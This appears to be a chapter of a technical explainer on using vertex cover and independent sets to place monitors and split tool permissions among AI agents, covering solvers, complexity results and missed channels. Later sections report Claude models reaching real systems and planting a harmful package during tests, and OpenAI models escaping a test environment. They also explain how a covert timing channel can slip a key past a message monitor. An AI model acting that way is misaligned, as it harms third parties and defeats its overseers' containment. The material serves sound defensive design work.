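Requiring every number to be 0 or 1 turns the linear program into an integer program, whose optimal solutions are exactly the minimum covers. General-purpose solvers start with the fractional solution, pick a component with a fractional value, and try it at 0 and at 1. They abandon a branch when its fractional total rules out a cover smaller than the best found so far.

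This is probably the easiest method for most operators, because the office assistant needs only eight variables and nine constraints, one for each edge, and more conditions are simple to add. If the office requires a monitor on the web reader, the minimum stays at four, because {W, M, C, S} is a minimum cover. If the office also rules out a monitor on the mail reader, P and K must both have one, and the minimum rises to five. If monitors differ in cost, only the sum that the solver minimises has to change.

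Specialised programs combine branching with many reduction rules. Akiba and Iwata (2016), in *Branch-and-Reduce Exponential/FPT Algorithms in Practice*, found exact minimum covers for large web and social networks, some with more than a million vertices. Such networks have many vertices with only one or a few neighbours, so simple rules can remove most of the graph before branching starts.

In 2019, the PACE challenge, a yearly competition for programs that solve hard graph problems, had a track for exact vertex cover. Each program had 30 minutes per graph. The winner solved 87 of the 100 hidden graphs, and the runner-up solved 77. Hespe, Lamm and colleagues wrote the winning program, which they describe in *WeGotYouCovered* (2020). It combined reduction rules, a quick search for good covers, and a solver for finding cliques, which are groups of vertices that are all connected to each other.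 The team also found that shrinking a graph sometimes made the solver slower.

The organisers chose those graphs to be difficult, so the winner's 13 failures don't mean that an operator should expect to fail one time in eight. The failures do show that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A dense random graph with a few hundred vertices can be harder to solve than a web network with a million, because it has no leaves or hubs for the rules to remove. The smallest set of monitors is probably easy to find for a network as small and sparse as Calin's.

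### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

Faster branching algorithms lowered the base from 2 to about 1.25, but the running time still grew exponentially with k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, gave researchers a reason to think that it always would. Under this hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

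If 3SAT needs exponential time, so does vertex cover. The graph built from a formula has 2n + 3m components, so a fast enough algorithm for vertex cover would give a fast algorithm for 3SAT. A formula can have far more clauses than variables, but a technique called sparsification first replaces it with formulas that have few clauses. The hypothesis about 3SAT therefore rules out any algorithm for vertex cover whose running time is subexponential in k, meaning the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of k.

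On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic published its own soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment and also counts how many it has. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is 2 to a power of order n log log n / √(log n). The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so no fixed c satisfies the hypothesis.

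The exponent shrinks very slowly relative to n. If we ignore the hidden constant and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still 0.66n for a formula with 2^100 variables, and it is 0.13n for one with 2^10,000 variables.

As Computational Complexity also points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences, so the lower bound for vertex cover could still have been true even though it had lost its support. Disproving the bound requires translating in the opposite direction, from vertex cover to satisfiability, without producing too many variables. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026), which gives a subexponential algorithm for a different graph problem, identifies this as the general obstacle. The formula's size must grow only in proportion to the parameter, which for vertex cover is k.

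Vertex cover meets that condition. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane (2001), in *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?*, gave reductions that turn a subexponential algorithm for 3SAT into subexponential algorithms for vertex cover and independent set. With the new algorithm, one such translation is short:

1. Use linear programming to shrink the graph to at most 2k components.
2. Create a variable for each remaining component, which is true if the component has a monitor. For each risky edge, add a clause that requires at least one of its ends to be true.
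3. Add clauses that describe a circuit of adders, which counts the monitors and checks that there are no more than the budget allows. This takes a number of extra variables proportional to k.
4. Run the satisfiability algorithm on the result.

The number of variables in the formula is proportional to k, so the running time is subexponential in k, apart from a polynomial factor. For large enough k, this is faster than c^k for any fixed c above 1, including 1.25284^k, so the old lower bound for vertex cover is false.

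The same approach doesn't work for every problem. Computational Complexity gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, for which the best algorithm still takes roughly 2^n time because translating the problem into 3SAT creates too many variables.

### Which lower bounds remain

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, limits how much further the exponent could fall. It rules out satisfiability algorithms whose exponent is the input length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't save that much, so they are consistent with it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can replace the failed hypothesis in many proofs.

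For vertex cover, Brunner and colleagues show that the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out an exponent of k^0.99, or any other fixed power of k below 1. It does not rule out k / log k. For planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, the Exponential Time Hypothesis had ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than √k. They show that the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out fixed powers of k below ½.

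Molter recovers other bounds from the assumption that no algorithm can find s mutual friends among n people in time bounded by a function of s times a fixed power of n. One of these bounds concerns treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Vertex cover has an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the treewidth. Under the same assumption, no algorithm can make that dependence subexponential, provided that one can compute how large the treewidth must be for a given saving to appear. This doesn't conflict with the new algorithm, because the number of monitors, k, can be much larger than the treewidth. For example, a long chain has treewidth 1 but needs a monitor on about half of its components.

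NP-hardness is unaffected, since the proof with pairs and triangles doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. P versus NP is still open. Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) that the best known algorithms for 3SAT still take more than polynomial time.

Alkan (2026), *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that volunteers reran both companies' computer-checked proofs of the refutation with independent checkers. In early November, outside researchers supplied a missing computer-checked step linking the companies' models of computation to a standard one. Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams were organising a public examination but had given no verdict by 7 November. Later that month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, which Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes as simpler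 than the originals.

None of this helps an operator place monitors. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's settings to calculate when the algorithm starts to improve on trying every assignment. The version with the best running time still tries every assignment on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula that large, let alone the graph of an AI system that would produce one.

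## Approximation algorithms and the factor-two limit

When an exact search takes too long, one pass through the list of risky edges finds a cover at most twice the minimum size. OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two for every graph is NP-hard.

### Monitoring both ends of an edge

The simplest algorithm goes through the risky edges in any order. If neither end of an edge has a monitor, it puts monitors on both ends. Otherwise, it skips the edge.

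In the office assistant, the first edge on the list is W–P, so W and P get monitors. These also cover M–P and W–K. The next uncovered edge is M–K, so M and K get monitors too. P already covers P–C and P–S. F–S adds F and S. K already covers K–C, and C–D adds C and D. All eight components now have monitors, exactly twice the minimum of four.

The result can never be worse than that. No two of the chosen edges share a component, because a shared component would already have had a monitor when the algorithm reached the second edge. The chosen edges therefore form a matching, and any cover needs at least one monitor for each of them. The algorithm uses two for each. (If a danger needed three components together, monitoring all three would give a factor of three in the same way.)

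The order of the edges can greatly affect the size of the cover. If P–C comes first, followed by W–K and F–S, the algorithm uses six monitors. If P–S comes first and K–C second, it stops with P, S, K and C, which is a minimum cover. Each run is so quick that an operator can try many orders and keep the smallest cover.

Monitoring only one end of each uncovered edge, chosen arbitrarily, loses the factor-two guarantee. If 99 components interact only with a single hub, an algorithm that always picked the outer end would use 99 monitors, when one on the hub is enough. Monitoring both ends would use two. Choosing the end by a fair coin toss keeps the guarantee on average. If a minimum cover has k members, each toss picks one of them with probability at least ½, and once all k have monitors, no uncovered edge is left. The expected number of tosses, and therefore of monitors, is at most 2k.

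The operator can also remove any monitor whose component has only monitored neighbours. Starting from all eight components of the office assistant, removing W, M, F and D leaves {P, K, C, S}. This step can only help, but it doesn't improve the guarantee by any fixed amount. Suppose a hub has risky edges to 19 other components, and 18 of those form nine pairs, with a risky edge inside each pair. Ten monitors are enough, one on the hub and one in each pair. The algorithm may put monitors on all 20 components, and if the operator then removes the hub's monitor first, the other 19 have to stay.

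### Choosing the busiest component first

A more natural method is to repeatedly monitor the component with the most uncovered edges until every edge has a monitor. In the office assistant, this greedy method starts with P, which has four edges. It then picks K, which has three uncovered edges, more than any other component. Only F–S and C–D are left, and each needs one more monitor, which brings the total to four, the minimum.

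On other graphs the greedy method can do much worse than the matching algorithm. Suppose 100 agents share a set of tools. Fifty tools have risky edges to two agents each, 33 have risky edges to three each, 25 to four each, and so on up to a single tool with risky edges to all 100. Tools with the same number of risky edges have no agents in common.

Each agent uses at most 99 tools, so the greedy method begins with the tool that has 100 agents. Each agent then has at most 98 uncovered edges, so the tool with 99 agents has the most and is chosen next. This pattern continues through the tools with fewer agents until the method has monitored all 382 tools. Monitoring the 100 agents would have been enough, and the matching algorithm would have monitored at most 200 components.

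With 1,000 agents, the greedy method produces a cover about six times the minimum size. This factor grows roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of agents, so no constant factor holds for every graph. Still, the greedy method often does better on ordinary graphs, so it makes sense to run both methods and keep the smaller cover.

### When monitors differ in cost

The matching algorithm doesn't account for cost. If one end of an edge is much more expensive to monitor than the other, monitoring both may cost far more than twice the minimum. The local-ratio method, which Reuven Bar-Yehuda and Shimon Even introduced in the 1980s, fixes this. For each edge, it subtracts the smaller of the two ends' remaining costs from both ends. A component gets a monitor when its remaining cost reaches zero.

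Suppose the planner's monitor has weight 3, because the planner handles many messages, and every other monitor has weight 1. The algorithm subtracts weight for only four edges, because each of the others already has an endpoint with zero remaining weight when the algorithm reaches it.

| Edge | Amount subtracted from each end | Components that reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| W–P | 1 | W |
| M–P | 1 | M |
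| P–C | 1 | P and C |
| F–S | 1 | F and S |

The method monitors W, M, P, C, F and S, at a cost of 8. Every cover includes at least one end of each edge, and the total subtracted from a component never exceeds its cost. So any cover costs at least the sum of the amounts in the table, which is 4. The chosen monitors cost at most twice that sum, because each amount was subtracted from two components.

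In this example, the operator can then remove P, whose neighbours all have monitors, and F. The remaining cover, {W, M, C, S}, costs 4, so the table also proves that no cover is cheaper. The cover {P, K, C, S} would cost 6. When all monitors cost the same, the local-ratio method is the same as the matching algorithm.

The linear program from the exact methods also gives a factor of two if it minimises total cost, which is the sum of each component's value times the cost of its monitor. The operator then monitors every component with a value of at least ½. This covers every edge, because the values at its two ends must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Rounding at most doubles each value, so the cover costs at most twice the fractional total, which is no more than the cost of the cheapest cover.

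Better rounding alone can't bring the factor much below two. If 100 components all interact with one another, assigning ½ to each gives a fractional total of 50, but an actual cover needs 99 monitors. Comparing a cover only with the fractional total therefore can't prove a factor below 1.98 for this graph, and this bound approaches two as the number of components grows.

The best known general algorithm improves only slightly on a factor of two. According to *Vertex Cover between √2 and 2*, a summary of the problem from August 2026, George Karakostas's algorithm achieves a factor of 2 minus a constant divided by √(log n), where n is the number of components. It uses semidefinite programming, which assigns vectors to the components instead of single numbers and so allows stronger constraints. Squaring the number of components doubles its logarithm and shrinks the improvement by a factor of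 about 1.4. The improvement approaches zero as graphs grow, so the algorithm doesn't guarantee any fixed factor below two, such as 1.99, for all graphs.

### How to prove that a factor is out of reach

The NP-hardness proof with pairs and triangles does little to show that approximation is hard. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, it produces a graph that needs 900 monitors if all the clauses can hold at once, and at least 901 if they can't. An algorithm that came within 1% of the minimum could return 905 monitors in either case, so its answer wouldn't show whether the clauses can all hold.

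A gap reduction turns a formula into a graph that has a small vertex cover if the formula can be satisfied, and only much larger covers if it can't. Such reductions start from the PCP theorem of the early 1990s, which shows how to turn any formula into one where either all the clauses can hold at once or at least a fixed share of them must fail.

Suppose a reduction produces a graph of 1,000 components whose smallest cover has at most 510 monitors in the first case and at least 990 in the second. An algorithm with a factor of 1.9 would use at most 969 monitors in the first case and at least 990 in the second. The number of monitors it used would show whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, so guaranteeing a factor of 1.9 must be NP-hard. A factor of two would allow 1,020 monitors in the first case, more than the graph has components, so the guarantee would not distinguish the two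 cases.

The known lower bounds for vertex cover come from wider and wider gaps.

| Result | A cover exists with about | Or every cover needs about | Factors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinur and Safra, in *On the hardness of approximating vertex cover* (2005) | 62% of components | 84% | below 1.3606 |
| 2-to-2 games theorem (2018) | 71% | nearly 100% | below √2, about 1.414 |
| Subhash Khot and Oded Regev (2008), using the Unique Games Conjecture | just over 50% | nearly 100% | below 2 |

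The last row depended on an unproved conjecture until autumn 2026. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (October 2026) still gives √2 as the best NP-hardness result.

### Unique games

In a unique game, each variable is given a label from a fixed list, and each constraint links two variables. For any label given to one variable, exactly one label for the other satisfies the constraint. For example, suppose three agents each choose A or B, and each pair has a constraint that the two choose differently. At most two of the three constraints can hold.

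If all the constraints of a game can hold together, finding the labels is easy, because trying each label for one variable determines the labels of every variable connected to it. Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard when a few constraints must fail. Under his conjecture, for any small positive ε and δ, there is a list of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where at least a 1 − ε share of the constraints can hold from games where at most a δ share can. The 2-to-2 games theorem is a similar result for looser constraints, in which labels come in pairs and each label accepts either member of a matching pair on the other side.

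Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, explains how to turn a unique game into a graph for vertex cover.

1. For each variable, draw one component for every subset of the labels. Three labels give eight components.
2. Give each subset a weight equal to the chance of getting it by including each label independently with a probability p slightly below ½.
3. Join two subsets of the same variable if they have no label in common.
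4. If a constraint links two variables, join a subset of one to a subset of the other if no choice of one label from each satisfies the constraint.

Suppose some choice of labels satisfies all the constraints. For each variable, take every subset that contains its chosen label. Two such subsets for the same variable share that label, and two for linked variables contain a pair of labels that satisfies the constraint. No edge joins any two of these subsets, so they form an independent set. Its weight is p, just under half of the total, which leaves just over half for the cover. If a few constraints fail, dropping a few variables keeps the set independent and loses only a little weight.

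The harder part of the proof shows that if only a few of a game's constraints can be satisfied at once, the graph has only tiny independent sets. Roughly, if an independent set has more than a tiny weight, then for many variables a short list of labels determines which subsets the independent set includes. For every constraint between two of those variables, their lists must contain a pair of labels that satisfies it, since otherwise the independent set would contain an edge. Minzer starts from a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, which follows from the original and rules out such lists. Every vertex cover must therefore contain almost all the weight.

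### The proof of October 2026

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture by giving a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games. Together with Khot and Regev's theorem, this implies that approximating vertex cover within any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

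A separate paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection* proves the same limit without the conjecture. It starts from the PCP theorem and established hardness results for Label Cover, a related game in which one variable's label determines the other's but not necessarily the reverse. The limit holds even for simple unweighted graphs, where all monitors cost the same and at most one edge joins any two components.

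*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. Moshkovitz said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Here, a code represents a label in a way that lets small checks expose a wrong one. Minzer's reduction uses the long code, which represents a label by all the subsets that contain it. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither the long code nor the known short code. She also found the paper too badly written to read without AI help, and thought that a proof with a more natural code might still exist.

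*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the new code as a way to hide each label in a much larger space. The test adds noise that rarely changes how an honest answer decodes but disrupts other strategies. Earlier researchers had tried to get the same effect with more complicated tests but hadn't managed to combine them with the rest of a proof.

OpenAI also published the Unique Games proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Xie reports that the Lean version has 475 files and states the full conjecture. It also proves the PCP theorem and other major results that the argument depends on, instead of assuming them.

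A Lean check shows that the theorem stated in the code follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that it is the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The post also found that in about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xie compared the formal statement in the Unique Games proof with the conjecture and found that they match, so that proof doesn't have this problem.

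The collection marks whole families of papers as having Lean code, so the separate vertex cover paper may not have a Lean version. But the factor-two limit doesn't depend on that paper, because it follows from the checked proof and Khot and Regev's theorem.

Like every NP-hardness result, the limit rules out a fast algorithm only if P and NP differ. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of the new results helps settle whether they do.

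### Systems where every component has few risky edges

The factor approaches two only in graphs where some components have many risky edges. If no component has more than d, where d is at least 3, a fast algorithm can guarantee 2 − 2/d when all monitors cost the same:

1. Solve the linear program with values 0, ½ and 1. Monitor the components with value 1 and leave out those with value 0. If r components with value ½ remain, covering the edges among them takes at least r/2 monitors.
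2. Colour the remaining components so that no edge joins two of the same colour. By a theorem that Leonard Brooks proved in 1941, d colours are enough unless some group of d + 1 components all interact. Such a group has no edges to the rest, so the algorithm can handle it separately by monitoring all but one of its members.
3. Leave the components of the most common colour unmonitored, and monitor the others. The most common colour has at least r/d components, so this uses at most r − r/d monitors.

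Dividing r − r/d by r/2 gives a guarantee of 2 − 2/d, which is 4/3 when no component has more than three risky edges and 3/2 when none has more than four. The office assistant is in the second group, so the algorithm chooses at most six monitors for it. The algorithm does better than this because the assistant's graph is two-sided and needs only two colours. Even if the linear program gives every component ½, leaving out one colour gives a minimum cover of four.

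*Flexible Edge Cover* (2026) cites a result by Miroslav Chlebík and Janka Chlebíková that, even when every component has exactly three edges, it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum vertex cover within any factor below 100/99. Guaranteeing a cover within 1% of the minimum is therefore NP-hard for these graphs, although there is a wide gap between 100/99 and 4/3.

For large d, the best known algorithms achieve a factor of roughly 2 − 2 ln ln d / ln d. A randomised reduction from unique games shows that fast algorithms can do almost no better. The result no longer depends on a conjecture.

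### A good cover may be a bad independent set

Finding the smallest cover also finds the largest independent set, but an approximation for one problem can be useless for the other. In the office assistant, the matching algorithm selected all eight components for monitoring. That is twice the minimum of four, so it is within the factor-two limit for the cover, but it leaves no components unmonitored, while the best solution leaves four.

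How well the factor-two guarantee carries over to the number of unmonitored components depends on the size of the minimum cover. If 100 components need 10 monitors, a cover twice that size leaves 80 unmonitored, compared with 90 at best. If they need 45, a cover twice that size leaves 10 unmonitored, compared with 55 at best.

The graph of 1,000 components with the wide gap shows how much harder independent set is to approximate. A cover of 510 leaves 490 components unmonitored, and a cover of 990 leaves ten. The covers differ in size by a factor of less than two, but the independent sets differ by a factor of 49.

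A simple construction also widens the gap for independent set. It makes a new graph with one component for every ordered pair of old components, and connects two pairs if an edge joined their first members or their second members in the old graph. The size of the largest independent set in the new graph is the square of the old one, so a factor of 49 becomes 2,401. Repeating the construction raises the factor above any constant, so no constant-factor guarantee is possible unless P = NP. The gap for vertex cover can't grow without limit, because the matching algorithm always achieves a factor of two.

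Building on work by Johan Håstad, David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that independent set is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. With a million components and ε = 0.01, that factor is about 871,000, which is little better than the factor of at most a million achieved by leaving a single component unmonitored. Fast algorithms therefore give almost no general guarantee to an operator who wants to leave as many components as possible unmonitored.

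The problem is again easier when each component has few edges. If no component has more than d risky edges, one can repeatedly choose a component to leave unmonitored and monitor all its remaining neighbours. Each step settles at most d + 1 components, so at least 1/(d + 1) of all components end up unmonitored.

### What the limit means for a designer

Under the factor-two limit, unless P = NP, every fast algorithm will produce a vertex cover more than 1.99 times the minimum size on some graphs. This doesn't mean that an algorithm will use almost twice as many monitors as necessary on a particular system. The limit doesn't matter for a system small enough for an exact search.

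The graphs behind the proof are also very different from real systems. Xie notes that as the permitted error shrinks, the number of labels and the exponent in the reduction's running time grow like a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Realistic graphs may still be hard, but the limit alone is no reason to expect a poor result on them.

A designer can bound how far a cover is from the minimum for a particular system. If the matching algorithm chooses 60 edges, every cover needs at least 60 monitors. If the greedy method then finds a cover with 66, that cover is within 10% of the minimum, regardless of the general limit. This comparison can overstate the gap. If 100 components all interact with one another, the largest matching has 50 edges, but the smallest cover has 99 monitors. The designer would then need a stronger lower bound or an exact solver to learn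 that 99 is the minimum.

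## The unwatched components and the interactions assumed absent

A vertex cover leaves some components without monitors, but no listed risky edge joins two of them. Harm that starts in an unmonitored component and spreads along listed edges therefore reaches a monitored component at its first step. With monitors on P, K, C and S, for example, a hostile instruction from the web reader can reach the deployer only through components such as K and C, which both have monitors. Every step on such a route starts or ends at a monitored component, so monitors observe the whole route.

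Even with this containment guarantee, stopping the harm depends on how the monitors respond. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that a component causes alone, as when a deployer damages finished code without exchanging anything with the others. Two unmonitored components can also exchange messages over channels that the analyst judged harmless or didn't know about.

### Tools that one agent can hold together

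Independent sets are also useful for deciding which permissions to give an agent. In a conflict graph, each vertex is a tool, and an edge joins two tools if an agent could do harm by combining them. An operator can give a single unsupervised agent any independent set of tools, provided that no harm requires combining three or more of them.

A conflict graph can have edges that the interaction graph lacks. In the office assistant, no edge joins the web reader and the code runner, because a stranger's text has to pass through the planner or the memory first. An agent that held both tools would carry the text directly from one to the other, so W and C conflict. For the assistant's six tools, a reasonable list of conflicts is W–C, M–C, W–S, M–S, W–D, M–D, F–S and C–D. The largest independent set is {W, M, F}, so one agent can read web pages, mail and files as long as it can't act on them. Finding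 the largest independent set is hard even to approximate on large graphs, but an exact solver is enough for a few dozen tools.

The operator needs at least three agents to share out all six tools, because W, C and D all conflict with one another. One agent could hold W, M and F, another could hold C and S, and a third could hold D. Assigning the tools so that no agent holds two that conflict is the graph colouring problem, with one colour for each agent.

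The list above should also include W–F as a conflict. A request for a web page also sends text out, because the agent can put any text in the address, so an agent that held both W and F could leak a private file. With this conflict added, one agent can safely hold at most two tools.

Organisations have long had similar rules for people. A separation-of-duty rule might prevent the same employee from both registering a supplier and approving payments to it. A static rule bars anyone from holding both permissions, which corresponds to an edge in the conflict graph. A dynamic rule lets one person hold both but not use them in the same session. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a related principle called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs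 can keep the keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open it.

Splitting tools between agents gives weaker protection than splitting duties between employees. Two employees must both decide to cheat, but hostile text that one agent reads can reach another in an ordinary message. The split therefore helps only if the operator also closes or monitors the channel between the agents.

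### Counting the assumptions

A set of m unmonitored components contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and coverage is complete only if none of these pairs has a risky interaction. In the office assistant, the unmonitored components W, M, F and D form six pairs. The assistant has 28 pairs in total, of which nine are risky edges. Of the other 19, 13 include a monitored component, so a risky interaction that the analyst missed there would still be observed. Complete coverage therefore depends on the analyst having been right about the six pairs with no monitor.

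The number of such pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of unmonitored components. With 60 of them, there are 1,770 pairs. If the analyst has a 0.1% chance of being wrong about each pair, independently of the others, the chance of being right about all of them is 0.999^1770, or about 17%, which leaves about an 83% chance of at least one unobserved risky edge. For the office assistant's six pairs, the chance of at least one is about 0.6%.

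A smaller cover therefore depends on more unverified claims. In a system of 100 components, a cover with 40 monitors leaves 1,770 pairs unobserved. One with 60 monitors leaves 780, and the chance of at least one mistake falls to 54%. The extra monitors in a cover that isn't minimum are redundant only if the graph is correct.

The 0.1% figure is an illustration, and the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A single wrong network setting may connect dozens of components. If all 1,770 assumptions held or failed together, the chance of a failure would be 0.1%, but a failure would make all 1,770 pairs unobserved edges. The expected number of mistakes is 1.77 whether or not they are independent.

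These assumptions also help in choosing between covers of the same size. The cover {P, K, D, F} leaves W, M, C and S unmonitored, so it relies on the web reader never reaching the code runner directly. If that channel opened by mistake, a stranger could run code unobserved. The cover {W, M, C, S} relies on the planner and the memory having no risky interaction, which is doubtful if the planner ever reads from memory. The cover {P, K, C, S} seems safer than either, although it still relies on W–F and F–D being absent.

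An operator can account for possible missing edges in the integer program that finds a minimum cover. Each pair without a listed edge gets an extra variable, which must be 1 if neither component has a monitor. The objective includes a penalty for each variable set to 1, proportional to the estimated probability that the pair has a risky interaction. The solver will place an extra monitor when doing so reduces the total penalty by more than the monitor adds to the objective.

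### Tests with an open internet connection

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that it had wrongly assumed such an absence. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published in July, describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth case, from January.

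Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection.

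The designers thought the graph consisted of the model, the machines in the exercise and the channels between them, with no vertex for the internet. One wrong setting gave the model a possible edge to every machine that accepts connections from the internet, and in one run the model scanned about 9,000 targets. In another test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company and found the real one instead.

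Some of the missing edges were indirect. One model uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company that the model hadn't targeted. The registry connected components that had no direct channel between them, much as the memory does in the office assistant.

Finding out which tests had been connected to the internet was also difficult. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI reported that some of its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but this search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million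 for closer review by Claude, which found no further incidents of similar severity.

A live monitor on the model would have covered the open connection too, since a monitor isn't limited to the edges listed in the graph. This is a reason to monitor a component that can do serious damage even when the minimum cover doesn't include it. Anthropic's July report lists live monitoring among the measures that could have helped, along with checking every route to the internet before the tests began.

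Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before a run, they should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision. Prompts should forbid the model from accessing the internet rather than state that it has no access, so that the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

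Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also faulted the models for tending to disregard evidence that the systems they reached were real. A better graph would have addressed only the open connection, not the models' tendency to disregard that evidence.

In OpenAI's case, the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Checking the settings might not have revealed this edge, because the models created it themselves. An analyst who assumes an edge is absent therefore also assumes that neither component can create it.

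### Channels that nobody listed

Saltzer and Schroeder explain why such mistakes are hard to rule out. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and to prove that a system meets it, designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. The claim that two components have no risky interaction is also negative, so it is hard to prove for the same reason.

Two of their design principles reduce the number of claims an analyst has to make. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults require it to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

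An analyst who lists only the risky edges treats every unlisted pair as safe. The operator can reverse this by blocking every channel that isn't on a list of permitted ones. This replaces the 1,770 separate assumptions with a single assumption that the blocking works, which is much easier to test. If the blocking fails, however, many edges may appear at once.

Blocking can't close every channel. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers how to run a program so that it can't pass information to any program except its caller. The obvious leaks are files, messages and memory kept between calls. But a program can also encode information in its bill, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can read the signal from changes in speed. Even a program that may only read files can send a signal if opening a file prevents others from writing to it. Lampson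 calls channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the effect on the computer's speed, covert channels. He thought there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Suppose an attacker controls both the file reader and the web reader, and both run on the same computer. The file reader could signal by changing the computer's load, and the web reader could detect the signal by timing its own work. At one bit per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key this way would take just over four minutes, and the web reader could then send the key out in a web address. A monitor that read only messages would miss the transfer between the two readers, even if it watched the file reader. Covert channels like this one therefore add edges to the graph that an ordinary monitor may not cover.

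Lampson suggests limiting how much information such a channel can carry if the customer can accept a small leak. Another remedy is to have components share less. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between its users. An analyst looking for missing edges can therefore list what the unmonitored components share, such as a disk, a log file or a network, and ask what could pass through each. This should be quicker than examining 1,770 pairs one at a time.

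### When new edges appear

Even a correct graph can become outdated when an agent starts another agent or discovers a tool. Lampson's rule for the first case is that if a confined program calls a program that isn't trusted, the second program must be confined too. The rule for monitors is similar but less strict, in that a new agent needs a monitor unless every component with which it shares a risky edge has one. Suppose the code runner starts a helper that can hand code to the deployer. The monitor on the code runner covers its edge with the helper, but neither the helper nor the deployer has a monitor, so the edge between them is uncovered.

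Permissions can also change. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to know whether a user can access a file, one must also ask whether the user can change the file's permissions, or change who is allowed to change them. Similarly, when there is no risky edge between two components, one must also ask whether any component can create one.

The number of monitors needed after a new edge appears depends on whether the operator can move existing ones. If the edge F–D appears in the office assistant, moving the monitor from S to F gives {P, K, C, F}, which covers all ten edges with four monitors. If the operator can't withdraw a monitor, the total rises to five.

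In online vertex cover, edges arrive one at a time and every monitor is permanent. The matching algorithm can take edges in any order and never removes a monitor, so it still uses at most twice the minimum number of monitors for the final graph. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *A Tight Bound on Online Vertex Cover under Edge Arrivals*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below two, even if it makes random choices and the graph is bipartite. They suggested a recent framework for the proof, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the argument.

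A small example shows why permanent monitors are costly:

1. Two agents, A1 and A2, and two tools, T1 and T2, start without edges. The edges A1–T1 and A2–T2 then arrive, so the algorithm needs at least two monitors.
2. Divide the four components into the pairs {A1, T2} and {A2, T1}. On average, at least one of these pairs gets one monitor or more. Suppose it is {A1, T2}.
3. A2 and T1 each gain a risky edge to a new component of their own. Monitors on A2 and T1 alone would now cover all four edges.
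4. The algorithm needs at least two monitors for the new edges, and it can't withdraw the average of one on A1 and T2. It uses at least three on average, when two would have been enough.

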